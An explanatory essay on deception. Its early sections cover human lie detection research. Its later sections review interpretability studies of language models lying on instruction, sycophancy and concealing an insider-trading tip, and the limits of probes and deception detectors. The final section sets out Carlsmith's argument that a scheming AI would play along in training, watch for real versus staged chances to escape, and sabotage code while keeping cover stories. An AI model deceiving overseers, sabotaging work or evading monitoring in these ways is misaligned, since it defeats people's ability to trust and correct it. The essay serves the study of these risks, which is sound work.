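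Agents who retire unnoticed rarely appear in the public record. Those who break down, defect or go to prison are much more likely to appear, so the known cases probably exaggerate how often an assumed identity takes over. The Undercover Policing Inquiry could partly correct this, because it is examining about 139 officers, including some whose targets never found them out. But it has heard that police destroyed relevant files, according to Morning Star's *Police admit destroying files in Spycops inquiry*, and some evidence will remain secret.

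In *Undercover Policing Inquiry*, the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen expects another interim report in 2027. But in July 2026 the Home Office began consulting on whether the hearings about more recent policing should go ahead (Foot, 2026, *Campaigners fear ‘spy cops’ inquiry may be shut down*). In November, people who had been spied on published their own report opposing what Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance describes as an attempt to shut the Inquiry down (*Spycops Survivors' Damning Report on State's Bid to Stop Inquiry*, 2026).

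## Why do observers notice so little of a liar's effort?

Lying slows people down by about a tenth of a second in computer tasks, which is tiny compared with how much answer times ordinarily vary in conversation. A liar in conversation can also reduce or hide the delay in ways the tasks don't allow.

In computer tasks, the lie effect has a d of about 1. Suchotzki and colleagues contrast this with a 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues, which covered interviews and similar settings and found that liars took about as long as truth-tellers to begin answering (d = 0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.10). A 1981 meta-analysis found a d of 0.13, which could also have been due to chance.

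### How little there is to see

A slow answer is one possible cue to deception, meaning an observable behaviour that differs between liars and truth-tellers. DePaulo and colleagues collected 1,338 estimates of 158 possible cues, including eye contact, fidgeting and vocal pitch. Most had no clear connection with lying, and the typical effect size (d) was about 0.1. Liars tended to tell less detailed stories, which was one of the better cues (d = 0.30).

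Even the cues that seem to work may be weaker than they look. Luke argues in *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019) that small studies and selective publication have inflated many estimates of their strength. For example, suppose a researcher compares 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers on a cue whose true d is 0.1. The result will be statistically significant only if the d in that sample is at least 0.64. If journals publish only significant results, every published study of this cue will make it look at least six times as strong as it is. Luke simulated this process and concluded that the existing research often can't distinguish a real cue from a false positive.

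Observers detect lies poorly, as one would expect with so little to go on. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled research in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without special equipment or training. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, partly because they called 57% of all statements true.

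These rates imply that lies give only a slightly worse impression than truths. If each statement leaves the judge with an impression of honesty, and these impressions follow bell curves, the averages for truths and lies are only about 0.2 standard deviations apart. Bond and DePaulo nevertheless call people's ability to detect lies "nontrivial", because average accuracy is about 0.4 standard deviations above chance when the standard deviation is that of accuracy across judges. Judges do slightly but fairly consistently better than chance, and, as with the lie effect, the size of d depends on which standard deviation the researchers divide by.

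The 54% accuracy rate applies to strangers who have nothing to check a story against. A wife who knows her husband's habits and can phone his office has better evidence than his tone of voice.

### A tenth of a second in conversation

A delay that is obvious in the laboratory can be nearly invisible in an interview. Suppose lying adds 115 milliseconds to each answer, the average in Suchotzki and colleagues' meta-analysis. Suppose also that the delay before a person's answers normally has a standard deviation of one second, because some questions need more thought than others and people sometimes stop to find a word. The d for a single answer is then 115/1,000, or 0.115.

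If an observer hears one lie and one truth from this person and picks the slower answer as the lie, the probability of being right is

P = Φ(115 / (√2 × 1,000)) ≈ 0.53

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that falls below a given number of standard deviations. The √2 is there because both answers vary. An observer with perfect timing would therefore be right about 53% of the time.

Averaging over many answers helps because the random delays tend to cancel out while the 115 milliseconds remains. If the observer times n lies and n truths told in answer to equally hard questions, the standard deviation of each average falls to 1,000/√n milliseconds.

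| Answers of each kind | Cohen's d for the averages | Chance of picking out the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 53% |
| 20 | 0.51 | 64% |
| 100 | 1.15 | 79% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 95% |

Computer tasks average over many answers, and they also reduce the variation in response times because the questions are short and participants answer immediately by pressing a key. If the standard deviation were 300 milliseconds instead of one second, 20 truthful answers and 20 lies would be enough to tell which were the lies 89% of the time.

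The interviews in the older meta-analyses had none of these advantages, as Suchotzki and colleagues point out. A detective has a further problem because the calculation requires answers already sorted into two groups. An experimenter can sort them because the computer told participants when to lie. The detective would need a large set of answers that he knows are true and an equally large set that he suspects are lies.

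So lying may still take extra time in interviews, even though the average d is only 0.02. If the standard deviation were one and a half seconds, a delay of 115 milliseconds would give a d of 0.08, which is within the margin of error. But the best estimate is still close to zero, and noise alone wouldn't lower the average that far. Other features of real conversation probably make the delay itself smaller, or make honest people slower too.

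### What else hides the effort

An interviewer who has just met a suspect doesn't know how quickly the suspect normally answers, and can only compare him with other people. Suppose usual answering times vary between people with a standard deviation of 600 milliseconds. An observer who compares a liar with a different, honest person will pick the liar at most 55% of the time, no matter how many answers the observer times. Asking more questions gives a better estimate of how slowly each person answers, but not of how slowly the liar would have answered if he had told the truth.

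Asking the suspect some ordinary questions first doesn't fully solve this, because the important questions differ from the ordinary ones in other ways. Suchotzki and colleagues give the example of George Zimmerman, who took a voice-stress test after he shot Trayvon Martin, a 17-year-old student, in 2012. The examiner compared his response to questions like "Did you confront the guy you shot?" with his response to "Have you ever driven over the posted speed limit?" Being asked about a killing is stressful whether or not the person is guilty. (Voice-stress tests don't seem to work better than chance anyway.)

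Preparation shortens the delay. In Walczyk and colleagues' staged theft, rehearsal cut it from 279 milliseconds to 84. Assuming a standard deviation of one second, that would reduce the d for a single answer from 0.28 to 0.08. In real life, the lies that matter most are often answers to questions the liar has expected for days.

Honest people also put effort into being believed. An innocent suspect may choose his words carefully, worry about how he sounds and check the interviewer's face for doubt. Suchotzki and colleagues mention the "Othello error", named after Shakespeare's character, who mistakes his wife's fear of not being believed for guilt. Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed. They suggest that observers expect liars to be tormented and anxious, so anyone who worries about being believed, even someone telling the truth, may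 look like a liar.

A person's general manner can affect whether observers believe them more than whether they are lying does. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo's 2008 meta-analysis found that people believed liars who seemed credible more often than truth-tellers who didn't.

Finally, liars outside the laboratory can choose easy lies, so observers seldom hear the invented stories that would have taken the most effort.

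### Do observers look for the wrong things?

People around the world say that liars avoid eye contact and fidget, but these are poor cues. In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested whether observers miss lies because they look for the wrong cues or because there are few good ones to find.

Hartwig and Bond first measured which behaviours go with being judged a liar, using 66 cues in 153 samples. Judges were most suspicious of people who seemed incompetent (r = 0.59) or ambivalent (r = 0.49). Eye contact made little difference to their verdicts (r = −0.15), despite what people say about it in surveys. Hartwig and Bond then compared these correlations with how strongly each cue was related to actual lying. The behaviours that made people look deceptive tended to be the ones that distinguished liars, and the two sets of correlations correlated at 0.59 in one analysis and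 0.72 in another.

Observers' instincts about lying are therefore more accurate than their theories about it. Hartwig and Bond conclude that observers detect lies poorly mainly because the cues are weak. If so, teaching people better cues won't help much, and an interviewer would do better to make liars and truth-tellers behave more differently.

#### Judging by one cue

People may still be able to use the cues somewhat better. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, ran nine studies in which people judged handwritten statements, transcripts, videos or live interviews. Judges who could use any cue did no better than chance, but those who had to rely only on how much detail the statement gave about things like people, places and times could consistently distinguish lies from truths.

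The strategy may work because it stops judges from mixing a useful cue with useless ones. A judge who considers several cues may notice that a story has little detail but still believe it because the speaker looks relaxed.

Two of the studies compared judging by detail alone with judging by several cues, including detail. Zickfeld and Elbæk's *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* reports that in Study 8, people who used only detail were right 58.9% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who also considered emotion, unexpected complications in the story and admitted gaps in memory. In Study 9, the figures were 66.4% and 59.1%.

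The evidence that one cue is better than four is weaker than the evidence that judging by detail beats chance. In Study 8, the Bayes factor was 2.45, so the results were only about two and a half times as likely if the number of cues mattered as if it didn't. In Study 9 it was a more convincing 7.95, but the single-cue group in that study also had an explicit rule for turning their rating of detail into a verdict, which may itself have helped.

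It is also unclear how well the method would work elsewhere. If liars and truth-tellers differed in detail by the d of 0.30 that DePaulo and colleagues found, someone who measured detail perfectly and used the best cutoff would be right only about 56% of the time. The 66.4% accuracy in Study 9 requires a d of about 0.85, so liars and truth-tellers in that study probably differed more than usual. Liars who know that judges are counting details can also add some that nobody can check.

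Communication researcher Timothy Levine agrees that the number of details is probably the best-documented cue, but calls the promise that cues will make people better lie detectors "false advertising". An average difference between groups is a poor guide to one person. A man who describes his evening in two sentences may be lying, or he may usually speak briefly.

#### Combining many cues

A statistical program can combine cues more systematically than a person can. If several cues each contain a little independent information, together they should predict lying better than any one of them alone. Hartwig and Bond's *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (2014) pooled studies that combined cues and found that the combinations could classify statements with nearly 70% accuracy.

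Results like this need to be checked on new statements, because a program can easily find patterns that arose by luck. Suppose a researcher records ten useless cues in 60 statements, half of them lies, and has a program find the weights that best separate the lies from the truths. On average, these weights will explain 10/59, or about 17%, of the variation in who was lying, which is enough to classify about two-thirds of the 60 statements correctly. On new statements, the same weights would do no better than chance. Statisticians call this overfitting, and Levine complains that cue research has a lot of it and relatively little testing on new data.

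UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* describes how psychologist Leanne ten Brinke tested her own earlier work on new cases. She and her colleagues had studied public appeals in which some of the speakers were murderers. A combination of raised eyebrows, smiles, fewer words and tentative phrases like "I guess" had identified the liars with 90% accuracy, but the findings no longer worked in the new cases. She still favours using multiple cues, because each can add information the others lack. That is reasonable if the added information is real, but the failure suggests that much of it wasn't.

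### Making the interview harder

If ordinary conversation leaves liars with attention to spare, an interviewer could try to use it up. Albert Vrij, a psychologist who has led much of this research, and his colleagues recommend three methods. The interviewer can make the task harder, for instance by asking for the story in reverse order. The interviewer can also encourage people to say more, which is easier for someone with real memories to draw on. The third method is to ask questions that a liar is unlikely to have prepared for, such as where the other customers were sitting in a restaurant the person claims to have visited.

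In *Increasing Cognitive Load to Facilitate Lie Detection* (2008), Vrij, Mann and colleagues had 80 people lie or tell the truth about a staged event, and asked some of them to tell the story backwards. Liars and truth-tellers differed in many more ways when they told it backwards. Fifty-five police officers then watched a selection of the recordings and recognised 60% of the lies told in reverse order, compared with 42% of those told normally.

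The best evidence for the whole approach is *A Cognitive Approach to Lie Detection* (2017), a meta-analysis by Vrij, Fisher and Blank. It reports overall accuracy of 71% with these methods and 56% with standard interviews. If that improvement is real, interviewers can make a liar's effort visible.

However, the 71% combines human judgements with statistical classifications based on features of the interviews. Overfitting can make the classifications look too accurate, and they don't measure how well a police officer would do. In 2018, Levine, Blair and Carpenter criticised how the meta-analysis combined its studies. Vrij, Blank and Fisher analysed the data again in their reply, *A Re-Analysis That Supports Our Main Results*, and maintained that the new methods are better.

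Mac Giolla and Luke (2021) examined human judgements separately in *Does the Cognitive Approach to Lie Detection Improve the Accuracy of Human Observers?* and found an average accuracy of about 60% with the cognitive approach. That is better than the usual 54% but well below 71%. The 60% figure is more relevant to an interviewer who has to decide whether to believe someone, though a properly tested statistical model might eventually be more accurate than the interviewer.

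When most people are honest, the practical difference between these figures is smaller than it may seem. Suppose an interviewer sees 100 people, ten of whom are lying, and is equally accurate with lies and truths. At 60% accuracy, he will suspect six of the liars and 36 of the honest people, so only one in seven of his suspects is lying. At 71%, the proportion is about one in five.

The theory behind these interviews predicts that extra mental load will hurt liars more than honest people, but load had no such effect in the reaction-time studies that Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues pooled, perhaps because the lies were so simple. The interviews may also work for a different reason. A liar may find it hard to say where the other customers were sitting because he has no memory of them, and he would find it just as hard if he were relaxed and had attention to spare.

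### Effort that doesn't show

An observer's failure to see effort is weak evidence that there isn't any. Liars put part of their effort into looking and sounding honest, which helps hide the signs of that effort. A liar with enough attention to spare can do all the extra work and still answer on time. His effort becomes visible only if the task is too hard for him, or if someone measures what he is neglecting to keep up, as in the experiment where people responded more slowly to a tone after a dishonest answer. A husband who lies smoothly over dinner may likewise miss the next thing his wife says, but this wouldn't show that he was lying, because honest people miss things too.

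## Do language models work out the truth before they state a falsehood?

They may, but the best-known experiments don't show it. When researchers tell a language model to lie and then disable certain parts of it, the model often gives the true answer instead. That makes the truth its fallback, but it doesn't show that an intact model works out the truth first and then overrides it, which is roughly what most theories say people do.

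The evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the internal parameters, so researchers can change a model's activations as well as record them.

### How to look inside a model

In one prompt from *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), the user asks for a one-word answer, tells the model to lie, and then asks for the capital of Australia. The model answers "Melbourne" instead of Canberra.

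The chat software inserts a few tokens between the question and the answer to mark where the user's message ends and the model's begins. These template tokens are the same in every conversation and contain no information about Australia. But the model runs all its layers on every token, so it can do useful computation on them.

Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block called an MLP, which then processes each token's numbers separately. Huan and colleagues mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads in each, or 1,024 heads in total.

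Researchers use three main methods to study what these components do:

- The logit lens. A model normally converts only the last layer's numbers into a prediction of the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, to see what the model would say if its computation stopped there. If the result is "Canberra", that layer contains the true answer. If it isn't, the layer may still contain the answer in a form that this conversion can't read.
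- Ablation. The researcher switches off a component, usually by setting its output to zero, and sees what changes. If the model then says "Canberra" instead of "Melbourne", it needed that component in order to lie, though this doesn't reveal what the component did.
- Probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations, for instance from many true and false answers, and then tested on new ones. Like the classifier that Lee and colleagues trained on brain scans, it can pick up anything that differs between the two sets.

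### How Llama lies about Australia

Huan and colleagues used the logit lens and found "Canberra" in the late layers at the question mark, even though the instruction to lie comes earlier in the prompt. They found several candidate lies, including "Sydney", "Perth" and "New York", at one of the template tokens, and "Melbourne" at the last token before the answer. At the earlier positions, the final layer replaced the cities with the next piece of the template, so they didn't appear in the text.

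Huan and colleagues call this "rehearsal". They also saw it when the model answered honestly, so it isn't specific to lying. When they told the model to lie, false answers began to appear at the template tokens.

They then switched off the MLPs at those tokens, five neighbouring layers at a time, and averaged the results over 200 prompts. Doing this anywhere in roughly the first 15 layers made the model much worse at lying, and it often told the truth instead. They had to check separately that it was telling the truth, because gibberish would also have scored lower than a convincing lie. Switching off the same MLPs had little effect when the prompt asked for the truth.

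Blocking particular attention links showed that information moves to the template tokens from the word "Australia" at around layer 10 and from words like "lie" at around layers 11 and 12. The last token then receives information from the template tokens at around layer 13. The model seems to combine the subject and the instruction at the template tokens and use the result to produce its answer.

Only a few attention heads matter much for lying. Huan and colleagues searched for the head whose removal reduced lying most, then for the best head to remove along with it, and so on. They used questions that the model answered wrongly less than 10% of the time when honest and more than 90% when told to lie. Switching off 12 of the 1,024 heads reduced the rate of false answers to that of ordinary error. The effect carried over to longer answers. When told to make something up about Jeff Bezos, the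 intact model described a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads switched off it described the founder of Amazon.

A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave similar results, although the important layers came somewhat later.

### Why a fallback isn't a first step

Suppose Twan is taking the Sheffield lie test and doesn't notice that a question is blue, the color that tells him to lie, so he answers truthfully. His answer shows what he does without the instruction, but not whether he thinks of the truth first when he follows it.

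Some of the ablations are like hiding the colour from Twan. Blocking the link between the template tokens and the word "lie" is close to deleting that word from the prompt, and a model that hasn't been told to lie will say "Canberra". The 12 heads may also carry the instruction. Switching them off shows only that the model needs them in order to lie, so they could instead be choosing a false city or suppressing the true one.

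Models don't always fall back on the truth, either. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief, such as that the capital of Australia is Sydney. In the small model Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the 208 attention heads were among the most important both for judging whether isolated statements were true and for responding to users' mistakes. When Pandey switched these heads off, the model agreed with false beliefs 81% of the time, up from 28%. Its accuracy in judging facts hardly changed (69% before and 70% after).

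In this case, disabling part of the model made it less truthful. How a model answers after such a change seems to depend on which influence the researcher has removed and what the rest of the prompt encourages. A plain question encourages a true answer, but the model is more likely to give a false one if the user confidently says "Sydney".

The appearance of "Canberra" at the question mark doesn't show that the model retrieved the truth before forming its lie. The question mark precedes the template tokens in the text, but a template token at layer 12 can use only what the question mark contained after layer 11, not what appears there at layer 25. The model uses information from the template tokens at around layer 13 to form its lie, so a "Canberra" that first arises in the late layers comes too late to contribute to that step. The model might have retrieved the true answer earlier in a form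 the logit lens can't detect.

A more direct test would be to damage the model's knowledge that Canberra is the capital while leaving its other knowledge intact. If the model uses the truth to avoid naming the capital, it should then sometimes say "Canberra" when told to lie. If it just picks a well-known Australian city, its lies should hardly change. This test resembles the experiment in which Debey and colleagues found that people lied faster when the true answer was on screen than when the false one was.

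It would also help to ask the model for something other than a lie, such as the name of an Australian city that isn't the capital. Huan and colleagues conclude that the model uses the template tokens specifically for lying, but they compared lying with ordinary truthful answers. The same components might be active whenever an instruction rules out the obvious answer.

### Looking for the truth alongside the lie

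The idea that models compute the right answer and then override it goes back at least to 2023. Halawi and colleagues showed models a series of wrongly labelled examples and asked them to label a new one. According to Pandey, the middle layers favoured the correct label before attention heads in late layers copied the wrong one. The models did override a correct answer, but copying a pattern of mistakes is quite different from telling a lie.

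Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* that something similar happens when models lie on instruction. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B statements like "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and asked them to answer "True" or "False". One prompt described the model as honest, one was neutral, and one described it as dishonest and told it to judge the statement incorrectly. Under all three prompts, probes could predict the model's answer from its activations well before the last layer, and were most accurate at about layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma.

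Long and colleagues infer that the model preserves the facts and that deception comes from a late change in which word it selects, though they accept that probes can't prove this. The result doesn't favour that explanation, because when a model lies about a true-or-false statement, its verdict is always the reverse of the truth, so anything that tracks the truth also predicts the lie. A probe trained only on lies could be detecting either one.

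The truth and the verdict match under the honest prompt and differ under the dishonest one, so comparing the prompts could show which of the two the activations track. Long and colleagues say that a single dividing line in the middle layers predicts the verdict under all three prompts. If so, that line tracks what the model is about to say, and the lie is largely determined by that point. They also found that the dishonest prompt changed the activations most in the early-to-middle layers, which doesn't look like a late override either.

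Pandey's evidence is stronger in one respect, because the prompts that encourage sycophancy don't tell the model to say anything false. In twelve models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, many of the same heads distinguished true from false statements whether the model was judging a statement or responding to a user. The updated version of one of these models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, was sycophantic only about a tenth as often but still had the shared heads. The update seems to have changed how the model uses the signal from these heads without removing it.

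Pandey concludes that the models register the user's error and agree anyway. To establish this, we would want to see the signal in the cases where a model agrees. The ranking of heads averages over all the prompts, and Gemma-2-2B resisted most of the users' mistakes, so much of the signal could come from the prompts where it resisted.

The override may also be harder to find in larger models. When Pandey applied the logit lens to three models, the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B showed a large excess in the signal (127%), but Llama-3.1-70B showed none. Perhaps the larger model doesn't first favour one answer and then switch to another. Pandey attributes the difference to large models spreading the work over many redundant components, which would make any single step harder to see.

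### Opposite day

All of this assumes that a probe for truth still tracks the truth when a model says something false. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that this assumption can fail. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to questions like "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and it worked well on new questions. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a couple of reversed answers. After that, the probe rated the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones.

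The probe had most likely learned to detect the answer the situation called for. In ordinary conversations that is the true answer, so we can distinguish the two only when someone asks for a falsehood. Such a probe might rate "Melbourne" as true when the prompt tells the model to lie about Australia's capital, even if the model represents the right answer elsewhere.

Lampinen and colleagues trained a better probe on data that included opposite-day examples, but it still failed in some conversations. Over a long conversation about the model's own consciousness, for example, the probe's ratings reversed for questions about whether the model had conscious experiences but stayed roughly the same for questions about basic science. Putting a science-fiction story in the prompt had a much weaker effect.

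By contrast, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that playing a role usually changes a model's words more than its internal representation of the facts. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures who believed things now known to be false, such as Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether. Training the model on 300 answers in character raised the probe score of these outdated beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. When asked "Are you sure?", the model defended the beliefs just 14% of the time.

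The two papers used different models and probes, and Lampinen and colleagues deliberately chose some extreme conversations. Sturgeon and colleagues also measured the model's reaction to a statement in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues measured its reaction to its own answer. That difference probably isn't the whole explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they presented the statement as the model's own.

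Sturgeon and colleagues also found a case where the representation itself changed. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in many other situations. In a model trained this way, false statements such as denials of historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the same scale, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time. If training changes what a model represents as true, the model, like a person who has come to believe his own story, may have little left to override when it states a falsehood.

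### Larger models and reasoning models

A model can't lie about the capital of Australia unless it has some stable information about what the capital is. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures lying by asking a model a question neutrally, then pressuring it to say something else and comparing the two answers. In its tests, larger models gave more consistent answers to the neutral questions, which makes it more reasonable to treat these answers as beliefs.

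Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that an internal representation counts as a belief if it is usually accurate, the model uses it to produce its output, it fits with the model's other beliefs, and it works the same way across subjects. For example, a model that represents Canberra as the capital of Australia should also represent "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false, and it should represent claims as true in the same way whether they are about geography or chemistry. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann tested two early methods for reading beliefs from activations and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways.

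More recent probes perform better. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied the four standards and found that large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and that pushing their activations along a probe's direction reliably changed their behaviour. The models' beliefs were only moderately coherent. These results support the idea that models have beliefs they can contradict when they state a falsehood. Lying requires such beliefs, but the results don't show when a model's representation of the truth becomes active.

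Falsehoods are also easier to detect in larger models. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six models argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, then trained probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They were 70–80% accurate on ordinary models with 7 billion or more, and over 90% accurate on a model of that size trained to reason.

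Larger models may represent the truth more clearly while arguing against it, but there are simpler explanations. Larger models follow instructions better, so more of their supposedly deceptive arguments are actually deceptive (79% for the largest model and 67% for the smallest, according to an automatic judge). The result for reasoning models also comes from only one model at the larger size. The probe reads the activations at the end of the argument, after the model has written the falsehood, so it can't show whether the model worked out the truth first.

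A reasoning model's chain of thought can sometimes show that the model worked out the truth before it stated a falsehood, as when it notes that Australia's capital is Canberra and then settles on "Sydney" as a convincing lie. Researchers who look only at the final answer would miss this. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) let two recent models reason before deciding whether to conceal something. About 87% of their chains of thought stated the eventual answer before he measured the models' preference, so his measurement partly tested whether a model would stick to what it had written.

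### Lies that nobody asked for

Most of these studies tell the model to say something false. The user expects the falsehood, so the model isn't trying to mislead anyone. Experiments on people have the same problem, but it is worse with models because a model may treat the instruction as a request to play a role.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to check whether a detector works. A test requires cases where we are confident that the model is deceiving strategically, meaning that it says something because of what the listener will come to believe. They compare cases that may only look strategic to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model trained to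 give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so a false statement might be honest. Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems, such as looking for statements the model represents as false, regardless of its motives, or using its chain of thought to decide which answers are deceptive. They think these approaches would help but not be enough on their own.

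Some evidence suggests that findings from instructed lies carry over to other settings. Huan and colleagues compared a model's activations when it was told to lie and when it was told to be honest, and used the difference to push the model towards honesty. They then applied the same adjustment to a model playing a salesperson with a flawed product. This made it more honest with a smaller loss of sales than they could achieve by rewording the prompt. But this model was also playing a role, with a goal the researchers had chosen.

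One way to test whether a false denial is strategic or a reflex is to change what the listener knows. A strategic denial should become less likely when the listener already knows the truth. Shkolnikov tested this with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model played a trading program called Alpha that had bought shares after receiving a secret tip about a merger. Alpha's manager, Amy, then asked whether it had received any non-public information. Gemma's preference for denying it was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't already know about the tip, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

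So the models' preferences depended partly on whether there was anyone to mislead. But the effect was much larger with positively worded questions (59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen) than with negatively worded ones (8 and 1). A general strategy for managing Amy's beliefs shouldn't depend so heavily on phrasing.

Shkolnikov also tested where the strategy came from. Giving the models a reason to conceal the tip had much less effect than also telling them to describe the trade as the result of public analysis, which raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Even without that instruction, a model could have learned the strategy from its training text, so none of these experiments shows that the aim to deceive originated in the model.

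A single false answer isn't strong evidence of a preference for falsehood either, because the software running a model usually picks each token partly at random. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, models read an equipment log and answered questions about it. When the software could have picked the false answer, it did so about one time in five, sometimes when the model had given the true answer a higher probability.

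Asking the model afterwards what it was thinking doesn't solve the problem. Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which they had picked, their answers were spread across the ten options. Those answers can't have reported an earlier choice, because every run had the same text up to that question and therefore the same internal state. Likewise, if a model says "Melbourne" and later claims it knew all along that the capital was Canberra, the claim is poor evidence of what it computed before it answered.

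### One mechanism or many

Researchers often describe the components they find as a circuit for lying. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) identified 46 attention heads important for lying, across five layers of Llama-2-70B. Huan and colleagues needed only 12 heads in their much smaller model. If all lies relied on a few such heads, a developer could monitor those heads or switch them off.

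The evidence for a single shared mechanism is mixed. Pandey compared the attention heads that matter most for lying on instruction with those that matter most for sycophancy, and found a 74% overlap in Qwen3-8B but only 25% in Phi-4. Agreeing with a user's opinion on a question with no right answer used many of the same heads as agreeing with a factual mistake, but the heads produced almost unrelated signals in the two cases. Huan and colleagues found that they could adjust white lies and malicious lies separately from lies of omission and outright falsehoods.

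Boxo and colleagues looked for multiple signals by training a probe, removing the pattern it relied on from the activations, then training another probe on what was left. They repeated this about 20 times in a model with 3 billion parameters, and nearly 100 times in two larger ones, before the probes did no better than chance. Each pattern might be another copy of the same information about deception. Arguments for wrong answers may also differ from arguments for right ones in vocabulary, confidence and the facts they mention, and a probe could use any of these differences.

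There may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that different divisions suit different purposes, just as biologists study cells for some questions and whole organs for others. A small set of attention heads might be the right part to study if the aim is to stop a model from saying "Melbourne" on request. Those heads could still be the wrong part to study in a trading program that says nothing false but leaves out the tip.

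## Which costs of human lying would a scheming AI also bear?

A scheming AI would have to do most of the things that make lying hard for people, but a language model could do several of them with little or no difficulty. It doesn't get tired or frightened, and it can look back at everything it has written in a conversation. It seems most likely to struggle with plans it can't write down and with telling a real opportunity from a test.

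### Carlsmith's argument

In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the case that scheming takes extra thought. Suppose a model has a goal it can achieve only after training, such as controlling the computers it runs on. It has to work out that behaving well in training will keep its developers from changing that goal. A model that aims only for a high score can skip this step and start on the task.

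The schemer has to look for chances to act, often enough not to miss a good one and carefully enough not to fall for a fake one that its developers have staged. Carlsmith compares this to deciding when to commit a crime in a police state, where the police constantly try to trick people into committing crimes and control much of what those people know. If the schemer waits too long, people have more time to make AI safe, perhaps with the schemer's help. If it spends too much thought looking for chances, it does its work worse and training penalises it.

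A schemer could also start undermining its overseers before it has a chance to escape, for example by hiding flaws in the code it writes. It then has to do the damage without getting caught, which takes excuses and consistent cover stories. Carlsmith's example is a spy in the Manhattan Project, who could act just like a loyal employee only as long as he didn't sabotage the work.

A schemer that doesn't attempt early sabotage can mostly behave like a model that simply seeks reward until an obvious opportunity appears. This takes less effort but makes it less dangerous in the meantime. Carlsmith thinks deciding to scheme is probably easy, recognising a real opportunity is harder, and early sabotage is harder still.

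He expects deception to take some extra effort because the facts an honest person reports are already consistent with each other. An innocent suspect only has to remember where he was on the night of the murder, while the murderer has to invent details and make them fit together.

#### Putting a number on it

Carlsmith tries to estimate how much computation a model would use just to decide to play along. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can do up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If the decision takes ten steps, and the model can't start on its task until it has decided, scheming uses up 0.1% of the computation.

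Scheming may also have an advantage, because many aims would lead a model to behave as its developers want during training, and some of these are simpler to represent than the aim the developers intended. But Carlsmith estimates that representing a concept like honesty takes at most a millionth of a very large model's parameters, so a simpler aim would save very little. He guesses that the computation lost to scheming matters more, though he calls the calculation hazy and says both effects could be too small to affect the outcome of training.

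The share of computation that the decision takes also depends heavily on the model. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. If each layer allows ten steps, as in Carlsmith's example, a forward pass has 320 steps and the decision takes about 3% of them. If the model makes the decision only once while writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the share falls to about 0.003%. So whether a model can reuse the decision matters more than how long the decision takes.

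Carlsmith also considers a more speculative cost, which is that a schemer may do a task less well because it values the task only as a means to something else. He imagines two equally clever people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years, one because he loves stacking bricks and the other for a payment at the end. Carlsmith would bet on the first to do it better, since someone who cares about bricks develops tastes and habits that suit the work. A flight attendant who sympathises with a rude passenger may have a similar advantage over one who fakes a smile. However, people who work only for a further end often do very well, and Carlsmith puts little weight on this argument.

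### The reply from human experience

One reply is that deceiving people often isn't very hard in absolute terms. When people lie and still don't get what they want, often the lie was believed but their goal was hard to achieve. For example, a student may easily persuade her tutor that she was ill, then fail to finish her essay during the extension.

Deception can save effort when the honest task is hard. If developers ask a model to search a million lines of code for a subtle flaw, reporting without looking that there isn't one takes much less work than searching. A woman who gives a cold as her excuse because the real reason would take too long to explain similarly saves effort.

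Carlsmith accepts that people often deceive each other successfully, so the difficulties of lying can't be prohibitive. He adds that deception may be easy for an AI that is much more sophisticated than its overseers, as it is for an adult playing a bluffing game with children.

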